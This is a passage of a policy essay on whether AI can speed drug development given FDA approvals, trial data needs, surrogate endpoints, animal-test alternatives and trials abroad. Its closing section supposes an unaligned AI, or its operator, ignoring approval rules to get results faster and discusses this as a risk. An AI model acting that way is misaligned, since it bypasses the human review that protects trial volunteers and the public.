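Teslo also doubts that AI can design drugs that are nearly certain to work without much more data from people. Most AI systems for drug discovery have learned mainly from animals and from cells in dishes, which often respond to drugs differently than people do. Early trials could supply this data because they are small and researchers use them to learn how a drug and a disease behave, while large late trials mainly confirm whether the drug works. If she is right, slow approval of early trials delays treatments for current patients and also slows the improvement of AI for drug design.

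The reader at Asimov Press objected that an AI as capable as the best scientists would need no more data than they do. It might also invent quicker ways to get data, such as accurate simulations or lab-grown organs. But about 90% of the drugs today's scientists bring to trials fail, so the AI would have to learn far more from the same data than they have.

Someone would also have to check a simulation against results from real people before relying on it. To be 95% sure that it is right at least 99% of the time, they would need about 300 correct predictions in a row. Many of those could be predictions of old trials, as long as the AI wasn't trained on their results. But old trials tested old kinds of drugs, and a simulation that predicts those well might fail on a new kind.

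### How much proof is enough?

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (August 2026), Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs, propose that the FDA decide which trials to keep by naming the uncertainty behind each major requirement. The agency should accept a validated model or a smaller study if either can resolve that uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial if nothing else can.

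They give the example of a biosimilar, which is a near copy of an existing biological drug. Laboratory tests can compare the two so closely that another trial of whether the copy works may add little. By contrast, a drug that attacks Alzheimer's disease in a way nobody has tried in people needs a clinical trial, because a model can predict the mechanism with high confidence and still be wrong about how patients will respond.

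This is a sensible test, and it limits how much a clever prediction can achieve. The drugs that would change medicine most are often of a new kind, so they need the most additional evidence. They would still have to go through a trial, although the table suggests that it could be quick for a very effective drug.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to transform society at a pace set by how fast people and organisations change. Two of them set out their general view of AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove such obstacles and people who merely point out that clinical trials are slow. They would also ask how to make drug testing faster and what prevents companies from doing more of it by computer simulation.

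Kapoor and colleagues link to Amodei's essay as an example of the belief that AI will easily overcome obstacles. That is a little unfair, since the essay lists legal limits on trials and expects them to matter a lot at first. On the podcast, Amodei also worried that AI would discover drugs so quickly that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up". He wanted to reform rules written for drugs that barely work.

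Everyone in this dispute wants to change how drugs are tested, but Amodei expects the change sooner than Kapoor and colleagues do. The FDA still hasn't finished its rule on single ethics boards after four years, which supports Kapoor and colleagues. The speed of approvals in 2020 supports Amodei, although it took a pandemic to achieve.

### Lawful ways to need fewer approvals

Researchers can avoid some approvals without breaking any rules, but in nearly every case a regulator or a committee still has something to decide.

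| Route | What it could save | What someone must still approve or accept |
|---|---|---|
| Cells or computer models in place of animals | Animal studies and the animal committee's review | That the results make a first trial safe enough |
| Surrogate endpoints | Years of waiting for the final outcome | That the early marker predicts the outcome |
| Better drug candidates | Trials of drugs that fail | Every remaining trial |
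| Trials abroad | Some of the wait before a first trial | The trial, in the host country, and later its results, at home |
| New uses for approved drugs | A new application to the FDA | Any trial that tests the new use |

**Replacing animal tests.** Federal law doesn't specify exactly which safety tests a company must do before a first trial. The company has to submit safety data, but the data can come from human cells or computer models, according to FDA's draft *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026). On 21 September 2026, the agency replaced "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations to match a law Congress passed in 2022. The change doesn't ban animal studies or lower the standard of evidence (FDA, 2026).

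A company that wants to validate a new method has to explain which question the method answers and how closely it resembles human biology, and show that it is reliable and good enough for its purpose. The FDA then weighs the result alongside everything else it knows about the drug. It has already accepted tests on reconstructed human skin, instead of mice, to predict allergic skin reactions, whose steps scientists understand well. A whole body is much harder to copy, because the liver may turn a harmless drug into something that damages the heart.

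The agency is more specific about antibodies that bind to a single target. Under FDA's *Monoclonal Antibodies* (2025), also a draft, companies generally don't need animal studies longer than three months if they supply a careful risk assessment. They need no animal toxicity studies if the antibody has no effect in any animal species, or if animal tests have poorly predicted the harm that similar antibodies do to people. Animal tests can give false reassurance, as they did when monkeys tolerated TGN1412, the antibody that later nearly killed six men in London.

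Industry groups support the switch from animal testing to other methods but want clearer instructions on how to validate them, according to RAPS's *Industry says FDA guidance on animal testing needs work*. Until the FDA provides those instructions, a company that fears a clinical hold may run both the animal study and the new test, which would save no time.

**Surrogate endpoints.** Osteoporosis trials may soon get much shorter. On 19 December 2025 the FDA accepted hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint in trials for post-menopausal women at risk of fracture (FDA, 2025). Researchers can measure density with a scan instead of waiting for fractures.

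That decision came 12 years after the project began. *Proxy Praxis*, published by IFP, a think tank that campaigns for faster science, reports that the FDA has fully validated no other surrogate endpoint under its biomarker programme. Instead, the agency mostly negotiates with one company at a time. Teslo blames the delay on scattered trial data, weak funding and an unnecessarily long and opaque process. AI could have helped analyse the data, but it couldn't have made companies share them or made the FDA decide.

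The researchers drew on 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients, according to Femtech Insider's *FDA Qualifies Bone Mineral Density as Surrogate Endpoint for Osteoporosis Drug Trials* (2026). They could check bone mineral density against real fractures only because others had already run those trials. Diseases with no successful drugs have no such record, so surrogates are hardest to establish for the diseases where researchers most need them. Amodei suggests that reliable markers of ageing may be what researchers most need to lengthen life. To establish such a marker, researchers would first have to follow people long enough to learn whether changing it changes how long they live.

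A poor surrogate endpoint can also be misleading. Fluoride once looked like a promising treatment for osteoporosis because it made bones denser, but it didn't prevent fractures. When a reader at Asimov Press worried about bad surrogates in general, Teslo replied that she would accept some less effective drugs if patients got more drugs overall.

Better drug candidates would mean fewer failed trials, even if the rules stayed the same. If the success rate rose from 10% to 50%, companies would test two drugs in people for each one that reaches patients, instead of ten, so the same number of trials could produce five times as many medicines. Each medicine would still need its own approvals, and companies might spend the savings on testing more drugs, which would keep reviewers as busy as before. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI and the FDA*, expects the FDA's backlog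 to reach record levels.

**Going abroad.** Ball also expects a drug company to threaten to move somewhere with lighter rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. Companies already use Australia's notification scheme, and China's share of the world's phase 1 trials passed the American share in 2021, according to HHS. Moving a trial can shorten the wait for permission, but not the time patients take to respond to a drug. A company that wants to sell the drug in the United States must also convince the FDA that the foreign results are sound.

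The economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, sees a quicker opportunity in drugs already on sale. American doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, so if AI discovers a new use, they could act on it without waiting for the FDA. Tabarrok's example is dexamethasone, which doctors began giving to COVID-19 patients within hours of the RECOVERY results. But those results came from a randomised trial, which itself needed approval. Doctors acting only on an AI's prediction would be experimenting on their patients without a trial's safeguards or comparison group.

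### Those who don't obey the rules

Amodei assumes an AI that obeys the law. He writes that an aligned AI, one whose goals match what people want, "would not want to" break laws or harm people to get results sooner. If the AI is unaligned, he writes, "we're back to talking about risks".

That assumption is reasonable in an essay about benefits, but it limits what we can infer from approval delays. We can use them to estimate when lawful research will produce a medicine, but they are weak evidence about how fast an AI would move if it ignored the rules or worked for someone who did.

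An approval requirement directly delays only those who wait for approval. The law can still slow people who ignore the requirement, because suppliers and laboratories may refuse to help without the right papers, and the police may step in. How much this slows them depends on enforcement, which we can't judge from how many days a committee takes to approve an honest application.

A state, by contrast, writes the rules, so it can exempt its own laboratories without breaking domestic law. Another country's regulator has no authority over those laboratories. Rules can also have gaps that nobody intends to exploit. The American ban on dangerous gain-of-function research, for example, covers only work with federal funding.

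Biology and statistics constrain even projects that skip approval, since their cells take just as long to grow. But the evidence a project needs depends on its aim. A drug company needs large trials to show that its product helps patients and rarely harms them. Someone who doesn't care about safety can skip much of that work, so biology and statistics may slow a reckless project less than a careful one.

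Slow trials are therefore a poor reason to worry less about the dangers of AI in biology. Approvals may even delay the benefits more than the harms, because people trying to help patients are the most likely to seek approval. Review is still worth keeping because it protects volunteers from honest researchers' mistakes, even if others evade it. Other defences are needed against people who ignore the rules. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the most neglected of these is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm it fails to prevent.
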